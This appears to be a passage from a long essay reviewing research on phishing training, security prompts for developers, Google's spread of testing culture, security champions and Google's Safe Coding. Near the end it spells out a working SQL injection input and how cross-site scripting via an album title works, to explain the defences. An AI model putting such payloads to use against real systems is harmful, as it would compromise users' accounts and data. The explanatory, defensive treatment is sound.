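More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% ended at zero seconds, usually because the employee closed the page at once, though script-blocking software may account for some of these. Employees finished 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so they weren't leaving early because they had grown tired of the drills.

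A drill also misses some of the people who need the lesson, because it teaches only those who click on that month's email. Over eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once, and hundreds of people ignored seven emails in a row before clicking on the eighth.

A phishing drill contains no genuine emails, so it cannot measure false alarms. Even a large fall in clicks might mean only that employees had become warier of every email. Ho and colleagues did not study whether training changed what people reported as suspicious, and they warn that more reports would bring more false ones for IT staff to handle.

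### Teaching or reminding

Lain and colleagues had already found worse results at a large company in logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, and showed a randomly chosen half a training page when they fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087. The trained half also went on to do something dangerous, such as typing in a password, 27% more often.

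One reason may be that some employees thought the page had blocked a real attack. In a questionnaire at the end, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative. The researchers also say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies full of software engineers. Engineers may know more about links and attachments, but a lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main problem.

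The evidence for that comes from a later trial by some of the same researchers. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what a training page teaches from the reminder it gives. A Swiss company sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees, split at random into nine groups. People in one group saw a training page as soon as they typed in their credentials. People in another saw no page but got an email the next morning warning them they had failed a test. The control group was told nothing.

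The table covers everyone in these three groups who fell for at least one email by entering credentials.

| | People | Fell for two | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The page and the warning both did significantly better than silence, and did not differ significantly from each other. On clicks alone, the page did no better than silence, and the warning did better than the page. The last column represents only ten people, one person and two people, and most of the training page's advantage over silence comes from it.

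Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the reminder, not from the content of the lesson. Interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all who had failed repeatedly had closed the page without reading it, and the few who had read it said they already knew the advice. One of them blamed the volume of email: "It's the mass that kept from looking closer."

The warning was more than a reminder, however. It told employees that another failure would mean compulsory training, and it went to their managers as well. It may have worked because people did not want to look bad in front of the boss, which is motivation rather than attention. No group in the trial got a plain reminder with no threat attached, as the researchers acknowledge. What the trial does show fairly well is that people can improve without being taught anything. (A promise of chocolate for reporting phishing emails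 had no effect.)

If a lesson works mainly by putting people on their guard, its effect should fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored better on security quizzes straight after training but were back to their old scores within four to five months. In another study the gain was gone after one month. Lain and colleagues use fading to explain why trials disagree. Training helped in the six-week trial, where the emails came at least two weeks apart. It helped slightly at the hospital, where they came monthly, and not at all in the 15-month trial, where they came about two months apart on average. Three trials at different organisations are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation fits them. If it is right, a company that pays for training gets only a few weeks of alertness from each round.

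### Whether a better lesson would work

Defenders of training can fairly reply that these trials tested bad training. Hardly anyone learns to spot a forged email from a page they close after seven seconds. In early laboratory studies, volunteers spent up to 15 minutes on the material and got better at recognising phishing.

The hospital trial offers the best support for this reply. Among employees who were given questions to answer, those who had finished at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had finished none. This could be because conscientious people both finish lessons and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues argue that conscientious people in the groups given a page of advice should then have done better too, but in those groups the odds of clicking rose by 18.5% with each page completed.

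That answer is only partly convincing. People could finish the page of advice by pressing a button at the bottom, but they had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson, and fewer of them did. Those who finished the lesson may therefore have been more conscientious, and the researchers leave open whether it would help everybody else. A better test would randomly choose which employees have to finish the lesson, then compare everyone chosen, including those who refused, with everyone not chosen.

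Compulsory training has not helped so far. About 84% of the hospital's staff were up to date with the compulsory annual course, while about 2.4% finished a lesson in any one drill, but the course had no visible effect. In the Swiss trial, compulsory training did not significantly help employees who had already failed twice, though there were too few of them to rule out a modest benefit.

Hydari and colleagues looked at the design of the lesson page instead. When the page appealed to emotion, offered simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails, those who had clicked on one fake email were hardly more likely than others to click on a later one. Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. But each page was paired with one particular fake email, and there were only 17 emails, so it is hard to separate the effect of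 a page from the effect of its email. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can compare the pages with each other but not with showing no page at all.

Promising results have also shrunk in larger samples. In a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that interactive training increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. Their paper *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), which covered 12,511 people at such a firm, reported that training was ineffective.

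Much better training may exist. Ho and colleagues mention live instructors who explain each person's own mistakes, but nobody has tested this at this scale, and it would cost far more than a web page. For now, the larger effects come from changing what employees see or can do. In the 15-month trial, the company put a one-line warning at the top of the fake emails for a random third of employees. Those employees clicked 64% less often than those who saw no warning. A longer warning that gave reasons did not do significantly better. The trial probably overstates the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on its own fake emails. In normal use they would also appear on harmless messages, and people would learn to ignore some of them.

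UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend spending the money on two-factor authentication and password managers. A password manager fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, so when an employee follows a link to a forged login page, the password box stays empty even if she has noticed nothing wrong.

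## Telling developers to look for security flaws

In the Swiss phishing trial, a warning email helped people about as much as a lesson did. Several groups of researchers have tested whether a reminder also helps programmers, by changing a sentence or two in the instructions for a task. Developers who protect their code as soon as someone mentions security mostly just weren't thinking about it, while those who still get it wrong need to learn more about security.

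Most of these experiments are about storing passwords. A website should not keep passwords in readable form, because a thief who copies the database then has all of them. It should instead store a hash, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and repeat the calculation when someone logs in. The program should first add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that a thief has to attack every password separately. The calculation should also be slow, because a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses against a fast hash function such as the older MD5.

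### Forty students build a registration page

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 computer science students in Bonn a day to build the registration page of a social network. They asked a randomly chosen half to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use, and did not mention security in the task.

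Of the 20 students who had the instruction, 12 stored the passwords securely, compared with none of the 20 without it. The standard was low, since any hash counted as secure. Only two students without the instruction tried to store the passwords securely, compared with 14 who had it.

Some students understood hashing but did not use it to protect passwords. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) interviewed the first 20 students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* Five of them had not been told to store passwords securely but were using Spring, a toolkit with a built-in function for protecting passwords. All five could explain hashing in some depth, yet they had stored the passwords as plain text. Another student, who had been told to store them securely, could not explain hashing at all, but he found Spring's function and protected the passwords properly, although his page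 didn't work. In a pilot study, some students finished the task, read a questionnaire about password security, and went back to add the protection they had left out.

Knowledge still mattered. Of the 20 students without the instruction, eight did not know that hashing and salting were important for passwords, and two more thought their passwords were safe although they had done nothing to protect them. The researchers assigned students at random, so many of those with the instruction presumably knew just as little. But they could use the web, and all 12 who succeeded had copied code from websites. A student who has never heard of hashing at least knows what to search for once someone has asked for secure passwords.

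### Freelancers with a paying client

Of the 28 students who left the passwords unprotected, 15 said they would have protected them for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested whether developers do so in a real job by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site, and excluded one from the comparison because he suspected a study. Four of the 21 freelancers whose job description did not mention security sent a first version with hashed passwords, compared with 13 of the 21 whose description asked for secure storage.

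The researchers list what each freelancer sent, which shows how much the quality varied.

| Passwords in the first version | Security not mentioned | Security requested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14 | 3 |
| Disguised in a way that can be undone | 3 | 5 |
| Hashed with a fast function such as MD5 | 2 | 7 |
| Hashed with a slow, modern function | 2 | 6 |

The request eliminated most plain-text storage, but fewer than a third of the freelancers who received it used a modern method. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The researchers then asked the 18 freelancers who had sent plain text, including the one who suspected a study, to store the passwords securely. Twelve added a hash, but only four used a strong method. Developers who believe they already know the answer have no reason to look it up. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and sent back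 unsalted MD5 ten minutes later. Another defended MD5, saying he had used it many times without trouble.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the request somewhat. Only 25 of the 51 freelancers who saw a job description mentioning security took the job, compared with 23 of the 32 who saw the other description. If less confident freelancers turned it down, those who accepted were better at security to begin with. The follow-up message avoids this problem because it went to people who had already sent plain text.

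Neither experiment fully separates the effect of attention from that of motivation. Several freelancers thought security was something the client should ask for, and one wanted another €20 to add it. A freelancer who is asked for security learns both what to think about and what the client wants to pay for. Asking developers about their habits does not separate the two effects either, since 14 of the 30 who said they protect passwords without being asked had sent an insecure first version.

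Other groups of developers have also written more secure code when asked to. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Five of 21 protected the passwords when nobody mentioned security, and 15 of 22 did when the instructions asked for it. Danilova and colleagues concluded that disguising the earlier study as a real job had not made a large difference. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, reported that developers employed by companies chose safer methods than students or freelancers, but that their choices also depended on whether the task mentioned security.

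Developers sometimes store passwords securely without being told to. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub completed short tasks, one of which was to write a single function for storing login details. Nobody mentioned security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords as plain text. These users had more experience than the Bonn students, but they also had less to think about, because the students had to get a whole registration page working first. Even among the students told to store passwords securely, six never tried, and all six blamed technical difficulties.

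Asking developers to plan their code seems to help less than telling them to look for security flaws. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked half of 138 developers to write down, before coding, how their password code should behave. This made the code only slightly more secure. Planning may not help much if the plan leaves out security.

### Two flaws in 160 lines

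In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to review insecure password code. Almost half wanted to release it, even though a reviewer has less to do than the code's author and might be expected to notice more. Freelancers whose instructions mentioned security were significantly more aware of security.

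Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed experiment on reviewers, reported in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. They had planted two flaws in the code. If a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, and it hashed passwords with MD5.

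The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One got no special instructions. The other three read a definition of a vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two of these three groups also had to work through a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a longer list by OWASP, the non-profit whose checklist Šmarjov studied. The other group's had only seven, all relevant to the code under review, and included the points that would reveal the flaws.

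| Group | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and the count of 28 fits the paper's total.)

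An instruction of a couple of sentences roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one flaw, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117, across three groups). Braz and colleagues write that reviewers with the instruction were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. With the instruction, the odds of finding a flaw were 84 to 33, or about 2.5. Without it, they were 8 to 25, or 0.32, which is about one-eighth as high.

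Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a useful effect. For the MD5 flaw, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the seven-question checklist runs from 13 percentage points worse than the instruction alone to 28 points better.

Everyone with a checklist had also read the instruction, so the experiment did not test the effect of a checklist alone. Šmarjov's more favourable result could still be right, because a checklist that mainly reminds people to think about security would add little for reviewers who had just been told to do so.

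### Overlooking a flaw and not recognising it

After the review, the researchers showed everyone the two flaws and asked those who had missed them why. For the log flaw, nine reviewers without the instruction said they had been concentrating on something other than security, which was the most common reason in that group. Six had overlooked the line and four lacked the knowledge. The instruction did turn reviewers' attention to security, since just one person in the group with only the instruction mentioned concentrating on something else. But it didn't make them read every line carefully, and six still overlooked the line. Four still lacked the knowledge.

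In both groups, the main reason reviewers gave for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience. Ten reviewers without the instruction gave this reason, as did seven with only the instruction. A checklist could not make up for this either. One reviewer who had a checklist considered the choice of MD5 during the review and judged it a good one.

These explanations came after the fact, and people may prefer to say they were thinking about something else than to admit ignorance. But the explanations are consistent with the counts. Most developers can see that a password does not belong in a log once they look at the line with security in mind, and the instruction raised detection of that flaw from 3% to 46%. A reviewer will object to MD5 only if they know it is weak or think to check. Those who know can spot it without prompting, which may be why seven reviewers without the instruction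 found MD5 and only one found the log flaw.

For a flaw like the one in the log, a company can get a good part of the benefit by telling reviewers to look for security flaws. For one like MD5, it also has to teach them why the code is insecure and keep that teaching current, since many of the freelancers had learned outdated methods. General security education may be less useful. Braz and colleagues found no significant link between having taken security courses and finding the log flaw, though reviewers who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code found it more often.

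Some reviewers assumed that someone else was responsible for security. Three of those without the instruction said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their job, and one expected "some separate security assessment". *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) found the same assumption in seven of ten interviews with professional developers. One developer, who worked on the front end that users see, thought security was more a matter for the back end, which handles the data. Even the one interviewee with a security background tended to assume that another part of the system had already dealt with security.

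Braz and Bacchelli also surveyed 182 developers. When asked what they focus on in reviews, only nine mentioned security. When then asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. Most worked for companies or projects that held developers responsible for security in reviews, but only 24% felt that their leaders gave them credit for it. Security was officially a duty for most of these developers, but it was hardly a norm among them. An instruction at the top of a review at least makes clear that the reviewer is responsible for checking security.

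### How far the result carries

Of the 522 people who opened the link to Braz and colleagues' experiment, 357 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 15. If people who knew little about security gave up when they saw the instruction, the groups that received it would look better than they should. In an extreme case, a quarter of the 522 would have started in the group with only the instruction, and everyone who left would have missed both flaws. Then 15% of that group would have found the log flaw, still well above the 3% without the instruction, but only 19% would have found the MD5 flaw, slightly fewer than without it. The result for the log flaw is therefore more reliable than the one for MD5, though the real bias is probably much smaller than in this extreme case, because many people abandon an online study on its first page.

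The experiment did not measure false alarms either, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers became better at telling flawed code from sound code or only more suspicious. Suppose reviewers without the instruction would wrongly flag 5% of sound pieces of code. If the instruction only made people more suspicious, false alarms would rise to about 29% as detection of the MD5 flaw rose from 21% to 61%. However, reviewers had to identify the actual flaw to get credit, so vague complaints about everything would not have helped them.

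Checklists might do better on this measure. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which students who inspected code with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. A checklist would be useful if it had the same effect on professional reviewers.

The reviewers also read the instruction once, just before a single review. If a company showed it before thousands of reviews, people might soon stop reading it, much as the effect of phishing lessons seemed to fade within weeks. More specific reminders may keep working for longer. The only reviewer who found the log flaw without the instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff about sensitive data, such as card numbers, ending up in logs. This is one person's experience, but a company could test the idea by giving some teams a general instruction, others a reminder about one specific mistake and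 the rest neither, then planting flaws in the code they review over several months.

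## How testing became normal at Google, and what security champions copy from it

A reminder can improve a single review, but its effect probably fades within weeks. Engineers will keep checking their work for years only if checking becomes a norm. The best-documented case of this is automated testing at Google. Few teams did it in 2005 and nearly all did by 2010, although the company's leaders never ordered it.

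An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a calculator might have it subtract 5 from 2 and report a failure if the answer isn't −3. Engineers can rerun thousands of tests whenever anyone changes the code. Writing tests takes time, as security checks do, and the benefit comes later, often to someone else.

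### The web server team's rule

The change began with the team behind the Google Web Server, the program that answers search queries. According to Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter in a book by Google's engineers, more than 80% of the team's releases at one point had to be rolled back because they contained bugs that affected users. In 2005 the team's technical lead began requiring tests with every code change. Within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the team was making more changes than ever.

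Engineers from other teams who were adding features to the server often found the rule frustrating. Bland, who joined Google that year and became one of its main advocates of testing, recalls in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014) that the web server team held firm. The lead introduced the rule when the project was going badly, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. But other teams saw a struggling project speed up, and this gave the advocates an example to cite.

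### Volunteers, newcomers and a ladder

The advocates called themselves the Testing Grouplet. They were engineers using the fifth of their time that Google let them spend on projects they chose, and they had no authority over anyone. They considered asking senior management to make testing compulsory, but decided that an order about how to write code would go against Google's culture and slow their progress. Other engineers told them, "My code is too hard to test" or "I don't have time to test". These objections were partly true, because Google's old testing tools were struggling with the load.

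After trying internal training, guest speakers and free books, the volunteers turned to less conventional methods. From 2005, every new engineer heard an hour-long talk on testing during orientation, usually followed by a practical session. The speakers presented testing as standard practice at Google, though it wasn't yet. The newcomers then joined their teams, wrote tests and asked colleagues why they weren't writing any. Bender writes that within a year or two, engineers who had taken the class outnumbered those who had joined before it began. Google's rapid growth helped spread the norm, rather than weakening it as rapid growth usually does, because all the newcomers had just taken the same class.

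In April 2006 the volunteers began posting flyers in toilet stalls, each a single page about testing. Some employees objected strongly, but the series, *Testing on the Toilet*, outlasted the complaints and has run to several hundred episodes. New engineers could earn a book or a T-shirt by putting up that week's flyer in their building.

The volunteers created a program with three levels, called Test Certified, for teams that wanted to improve but didn't know where to start. At the first level, a team set up automatic test runs, measured how much of its code the tests covered, and identified unreliable tests, but didn't have to fix them. The second level required a written policy that code changes come with tests, and the third required high coverage. Google later added two more levels. A team could move up one level in a quarter, and an internal dashboard showed everyone which level each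 team had reached.

Test Certified had helped more than 1,500 projects by 2015, when Google replaced it with an automatic score. BestHub, a website that summarises technical articles, reports that most projects stopped at level three and some slid back. Stopping at level three may not matter much, since that was the volunteers' original goal. A team can also reach a coverage target without testing well, because coverage shows only that a test ran a line of code, and the test may not have checked the result. Bender adds that when a team sets a minimum of 80%, its engineers tend to treat that as the maximum.

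From late 2006 to early 2009, some teams also got full-time help from engineers called Test Mercenaries. They joined product teams, ideally at least two at a time for three months, to learn the product and then introduce better testing. Hammant (2012), in *testability and cost of change*, says some were consultants from the firm ThoughtWorks. Bland says their success varied from team to team and was hard to measure.

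Nearly every team reached level three only after March 2010, when Google introduced a system that ran all the tests affected by a change within minutes. A team could set it up with one short web form. Bland calls the system the crowning achievement of the volunteers' work, and their campaign helped create the demand for it. But the system also made testing far less work, and nobody can say how many teams would have reached level three without it.

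Testing was not entirely voluntary either. The company did not order engineers to write tests, but the web server's lead did, and every team at level two had to adopt its own rule requiring them. An engineer who joined such a team had to write tests whether she wanted to or not. Today any reviewer at Google, even a junior engineer, can block a change that lacks tests. Both histories come from people with a stake in the story, and neither compares teams that got the class, the ladder or the mercenaries with similar teams that did not.

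### What a flyer in a toilet can do

Google's researchers evaluated the flyers in *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?* (Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2019), using company logs of how many developers run each command-line tool every day. They chose 12 tools that had featured in a flyer and compared each tool's use in the three weeks after the flyer with an estimate of what it would have been without it.

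The estimate came from CausalImpact, a statistical method for measuring the effect of advertising on website traffic. It projects a tool's use from the previous six months, adjusting for lower use on weekends. It also draws on more than 10,000 tools that had no flyer, giving little weight to those whose past use followed a different pattern from the tool's. If use of similar tools rises in the same weeks, the method does not attribute that part of the increase to the flyer.

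Eleven of the 12 tools gained a statistically significant number of users. The table shows six of the 12, with the expected number of users calculated from the two results the researchers report.

| Tool | Expected users a day | Extra users a day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns builds and tests when code changes | 70 | 264 | 378% |
| Tidies the layout of code | 73 | 138 | 189% |
| Writes documentation | 0.5 | 28 | 5,233% |
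| Checks whether a job will fit on its machines | 14 | 8.3 | 58% |
| Compares screenshots of a web page | 4.6 | 1.2 | 26% |
| Sets up a temporary system for testing | 16 | −2.4 | −15% |

The percentages make some of the effects look bigger than they were. The 5,233% rise was an increase of 28 people a day, and the median flyer brought in 13, at a company with tens of thousands of engineers. Still, flyers cost very little. Emails to mailing lists about another tool raised its peak use from about 8 people a day to 30, but use then fell roughly to its old level. Use stayed high after the flyer for the same tool.

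The sample may overstate how well the flyers worked. Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out six flyers whose tools never reached ten users a day, which would exclude any flyer that failed to interest people in an obscure tool. Even if all six had failed, 11 out of 18 would have worked. The three-week window is a more serious limit. Use of three of the tools rose strongly and then dropped off, perhaps because developers need them only occasionally. The researchers say they have not shown that flyers lead to long-term use, or that the tools make software better.

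Trying a tool also takes much less effort than writing tests for every change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study by Mackert and colleagues of posters that urged people to wash their hands. Observers hid in toilet stalls for 30 hours and watched 1,005 people before and after the posters went up. The study found no significant increase in handwashing. People can learn something new from a flyer about an unfamiliar tool, but everyone who saw the posters already knew about handwashing.

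### Why a costly habit needs several contacts

In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy described this kind of difference as one between simple and complex contagion. News spreads by simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, as when a colleague mentions a useful tool. A practice that takes effort or carries risk spreads by complex contagion, in which most people wait until several of their contacts have taken it up. An engineer who starts writing tests will finish fewer features this month, and the tests will soon be useless if her teammates ignore them when they fail. Once several colleagues write tests, testing begins to look like part of the job rather than one person's fussiness.

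Suppose 1,000 engineers work in 100 teams of ten, and 90 of the engineers write tests. The others hear about testing if at least one teammate writes tests, but start writing them only if at least three teammates do.

| Where the 90 testers work | Others who hear about testing | Others who take it up |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of 90 teams | 810 | 0 |
| Three on each of 30 teams | 210 | 210 |

Spreading the testers out lets almost four times as many people hear about testing but persuades none of them. Real engineers are less uniform, and some would follow a single colleague while others would not follow even nine.

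Google's methods fit the theory fairly well. Flyers reached people all over the company, which is a good way to spread news about tools. Whole teams joined the ladder, and the mercenaries ideally came in groups of two or more. If a team of six doubled in size, the six new members would all arrive from the class believing that testing was normal. The web server's lead avoided the problem altogether by setting a rule, which makes everyone on a team start at once. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the volunteers seem to have found what worked by trial and error.

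### Seeing colleagues use a security tool

Contact with colleagues also seems to matter for security tools, such as programs that scan code for flaws. In 2014, Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill studied the social side of adopting these tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that Witschey and colleagues then surveyed developers and found that the strongest predictor of using a security tool was being able to see peers use one. This does not prove that people copy their peers, because a company that buys a tool for everyone makes it both common and easy to see.

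Google's logs provide weak evidence that a tool spreads more when colleagues can see it in use. One of the 12 tools searches past code changes, and developers often put it into shared scripts that the whole company can read. Its use grew gradually for years after the flyer. The tool that Google had also promoted by email runs entirely on a developer's own machine, and its use stayed fairly flat. Two tools are too few to be sure, but security habits may be harder to spread if visibility matters, because much careful work, such as deciding not to log a password, leaves nothing for colleagues to see.

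For *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 engineers and security specialists and listed 33 things that lead developers to adopt security practices. Colleagues who practise security remind developers why the extra effort is worthwhile, while a lack of support from managers frustrates them. The researchers recruited the engineers from their own industry contacts, and interviewees may be wrong about what influences them.

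The sources disagree about whether engineers should be ordered to adopt a practice. Bland warns that orders "will almost certainly backfire" because programmers hate being told how to do their jobs. Larios-Vargas and colleagues observe that security is often not a concern unless an employer or customer insists on it. Google's history suggests that it matters who gives the order. The web server's rule came from the team's own lead, who had to work under it. Engineers may also accept more from someone who has helped them. The mercenaries spent time learning a team's product before they proposed changes, and Lipner credited much of Microsoft's success to specialists who set out to help developers.

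### One champion on each team

Many organisations now try to spread security through colleagues. A security champion is a member of a product team who takes on security for that team and connects the team to the security specialists. Microsoft's security advisers, by contrast, came from the central security team. Champions work in banks and other financial firms, in online retail and in government. Some companies have since relied on colleagues similarly to teach responsible AI.

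The UK Health Security Agency's standard *security champions* (2025) expects champions to take part in threat modelling and design reviews, respond to incidents and share what they know. They may not need much training to start. An interviewee in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) said the basic course took only a few days, although champions had to keep learning to speak the same language as the security team.

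The main argument for champions is that specialists are scarce. AppSec Santa's *security champions guide* gives the example of a company with three security engineers and 200 developers. If those developers work in teams of ten and each team has a champion who spends half a day a week on security, the company gains the equivalent of two full-time specialists. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into everyday development, adds a second argument, that programmers are less likely to see a teammate as an outsider who is holding them up.

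Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence that champions make software safer is poor. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) recommends them largely on the basis of practitioners' webinars. The interviewee who described the course in financial services had taught it. AppSec Santa repeats a trade statistic that companies with active champion programmes scored 25% higher on BSIMM, an industry survey of companies' security activities. But companies that appoint champions probably do more about security in other ways too, and a count of activities is weak evidence of how many flaws they ship.

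In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues followed what happened when a large e-commerce company appointed champions in five development teams. They used an OWASP maturity model to score how far each team had adopted recommended security practices, and found wide variation. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Five teams are too few to show how much of the variation was due to the champions, and the score measures practices, not vulnerabilities.

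The role can fail simply because champions lack time for it. The 20 champions in the example add the equivalent of two full-time specialists only if their managers give them the half-day. If managers expect as many features as before, champions have to choose between security and work that counts towards promotion. UKHSA requires organisations to give champions time and access to training. Its indicators record whether a team has a trained and active champion and whether that person attends a security meeting at least monthly, but a champion could meet both while the team kept making the same mistakes.

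Champions also need authority. Unless the team has agreed that a champion can delay a release, one who finds a serious flaw the night before a launch can do little more than the junior engineer with the outdated safety tests. Reviewers at Google can refuse a change that lacks tests, so they don't have to win an argument about the value of testing each time.

A single champion is also poorly placed to change a team's habits. One champion per team matches the first row of the table, where everyone hears about a practice but nobody adopts it. This may be too pessimistic, since a respected champion with official backing should have more influence than an ordinary colleague, and she can catch some flaws herself without changing anyone's habits. But if the aim is to make security normal, a company might do better to start with two or three champions on each of a few teams.

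A team with only one champion is also vulnerable to turnover. If champions stay for two years on average and it takes six months to find and train a successor, the team will have no trained champion for a fifth of the time. Google had the same problem with its flyers. When volunteers went on holiday, changed buildings or left the company, the flyers stopped appearing, and only 47% of the developers surveyed at headquarters said they usually saw one in their toilets. Google eventually gave the job to its facilities staff.

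## Google makes a class of flaw hard to write

Courses, reminders and champions all rely on engineers taking care every time they write code. Google's security engineers concluded that care would never be enough to prevent some of the most common flaws. In the early 2010s they began changing the company's programming tools so that engineers could hardly make these mistakes, even if they had never heard of them. This method, which they call Safe Coding, is the strongest alternative to training, because the flaws it targets have almost disappeared from the products that use it.

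### Text that turns into a command

The best-known results concern two flaws that let a stranger's text act as an instruction. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the text ends up in a web page. *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), by the Google security engineer Christoph Kern, gives the example of a photo-sharing site that notifies people when someone shares an album with them. The notice includes the album's title. If an attacker puts a small program in the title, the victim's browser runs it when she opens the notice. The program can do anything on the site that she can, such as copy her private photos. To prevent this, the site must escape the title by replacing characters such as < with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text.

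SQL injection does the same to a database. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a page for resetting a forgotten password. The user has a secret code that proves who she is, and the program pastes it into a command that means "change the password of whoever has this reset code". In simplified form, the command ends like this:

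`WHERE reset_code = 'the code she sent'`

Suppose an attacker sends `' OR username = 'admin` in place of a code. The command now ends differently:

`WHERE reset_code = '' OR username = 'admin'`

The first quotation mark the attacker typed closes the space meant for the code, so the database treats the rest of his input as part of the command. The command then sets the administrator's password to one he chose.

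### A thousand chances to slip

Both flaws are easy to fix once found. For years the usual advice, including Kern's own, was to train developers and review their code. In *Securing the Tangled Web* he wrote that this "certainly helps" but could not reliably keep XSS out of even a moderately complex application.

One reason is that a large web application has hundreds or thousands of places where a stranger's text might reach a dangerous function. If there are 1,000 and trained developers handle 99% of them correctly, the application has ten flaws. A better course that halved the error rate would leave five, and an attacker needs only one. To have a 95% chance of no flaws, developers could mishandle only about one in 20,000 such places.

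Developers also often can't tell from the code in front of them whether a piece of text is safe. Kern describes a profile page where people write about themselves, with bold type and links. The editor in the browser produces only harmless formatting, but an attacker can bypass it and send anything to the server. The flaw remains if the front-end developers assume that the back end checks the text and the back-end developers assume that the front end does. Braz and Bacchelli found such assumptions in most of their interviews.

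In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Kern was harsher, concluding that education had not proved effective against these flaws. Google's 2020 book calls educating developers the first and most important step. Both can be right if training prevents many flaws but still leaves far too many. Kern's evidence is that the flaws kept appearing; he does not compare trained developers with untrained ones. The arithmetic supports him, at least for a mistake that developers have thousands of chances to make, because even a low error rate would then produce many flaws.

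### A database that accepts only trusted text

A program cannot tell from a finished SQL command whether part of it came from a stranger, because text carries no record of its origin. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how Google got around this. A machine cannot check a rule as vague as "the command must be safely constructed", so the engineers chose the narrower rule that a command must consist entirely of text that developers wrote themselves. They then created a type called TrustedSqlString for text that meets this rule. A type is a label that marks what kind of data the computer is handling.

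Here is the password reset in simplified code, first in the dangerous version:

```go
db.Query("UPDATE users SET password_hash = '" + hash +
    "' WHERE reset_code = '" + code + "'")
```

And here is the safe version:

```go
var q QueryBuilder
q.Append("UPDATE users SET password_hash = ? WHERE reset_code = ?")
db.Query(q.TrustedSqlString(), hash, code)
```

In the safe version, the database function accepts a command only if it has the type TrustedSqlString. A developer has to use the builder to make one, and the builder's Append function takes only text written between quotation marks in the program itself. The question marks are placeholders for the new password hash and the reset code, which the program sends separately and the database treats purely as values. If the attacker sends `' OR username = 'admin`, the database looks for a reset code with exactly those characters and finds none.

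A developer might forget all this and try to append the user's reset code to the command. The reset code has the wrong type because it is a variable, whose contents nobody knows until a user fills it in. The compiler, which turns what developers write into a program a computer can run, stops with an error that points her to the safe method, and she can't ship the program until she fixes the mistake.

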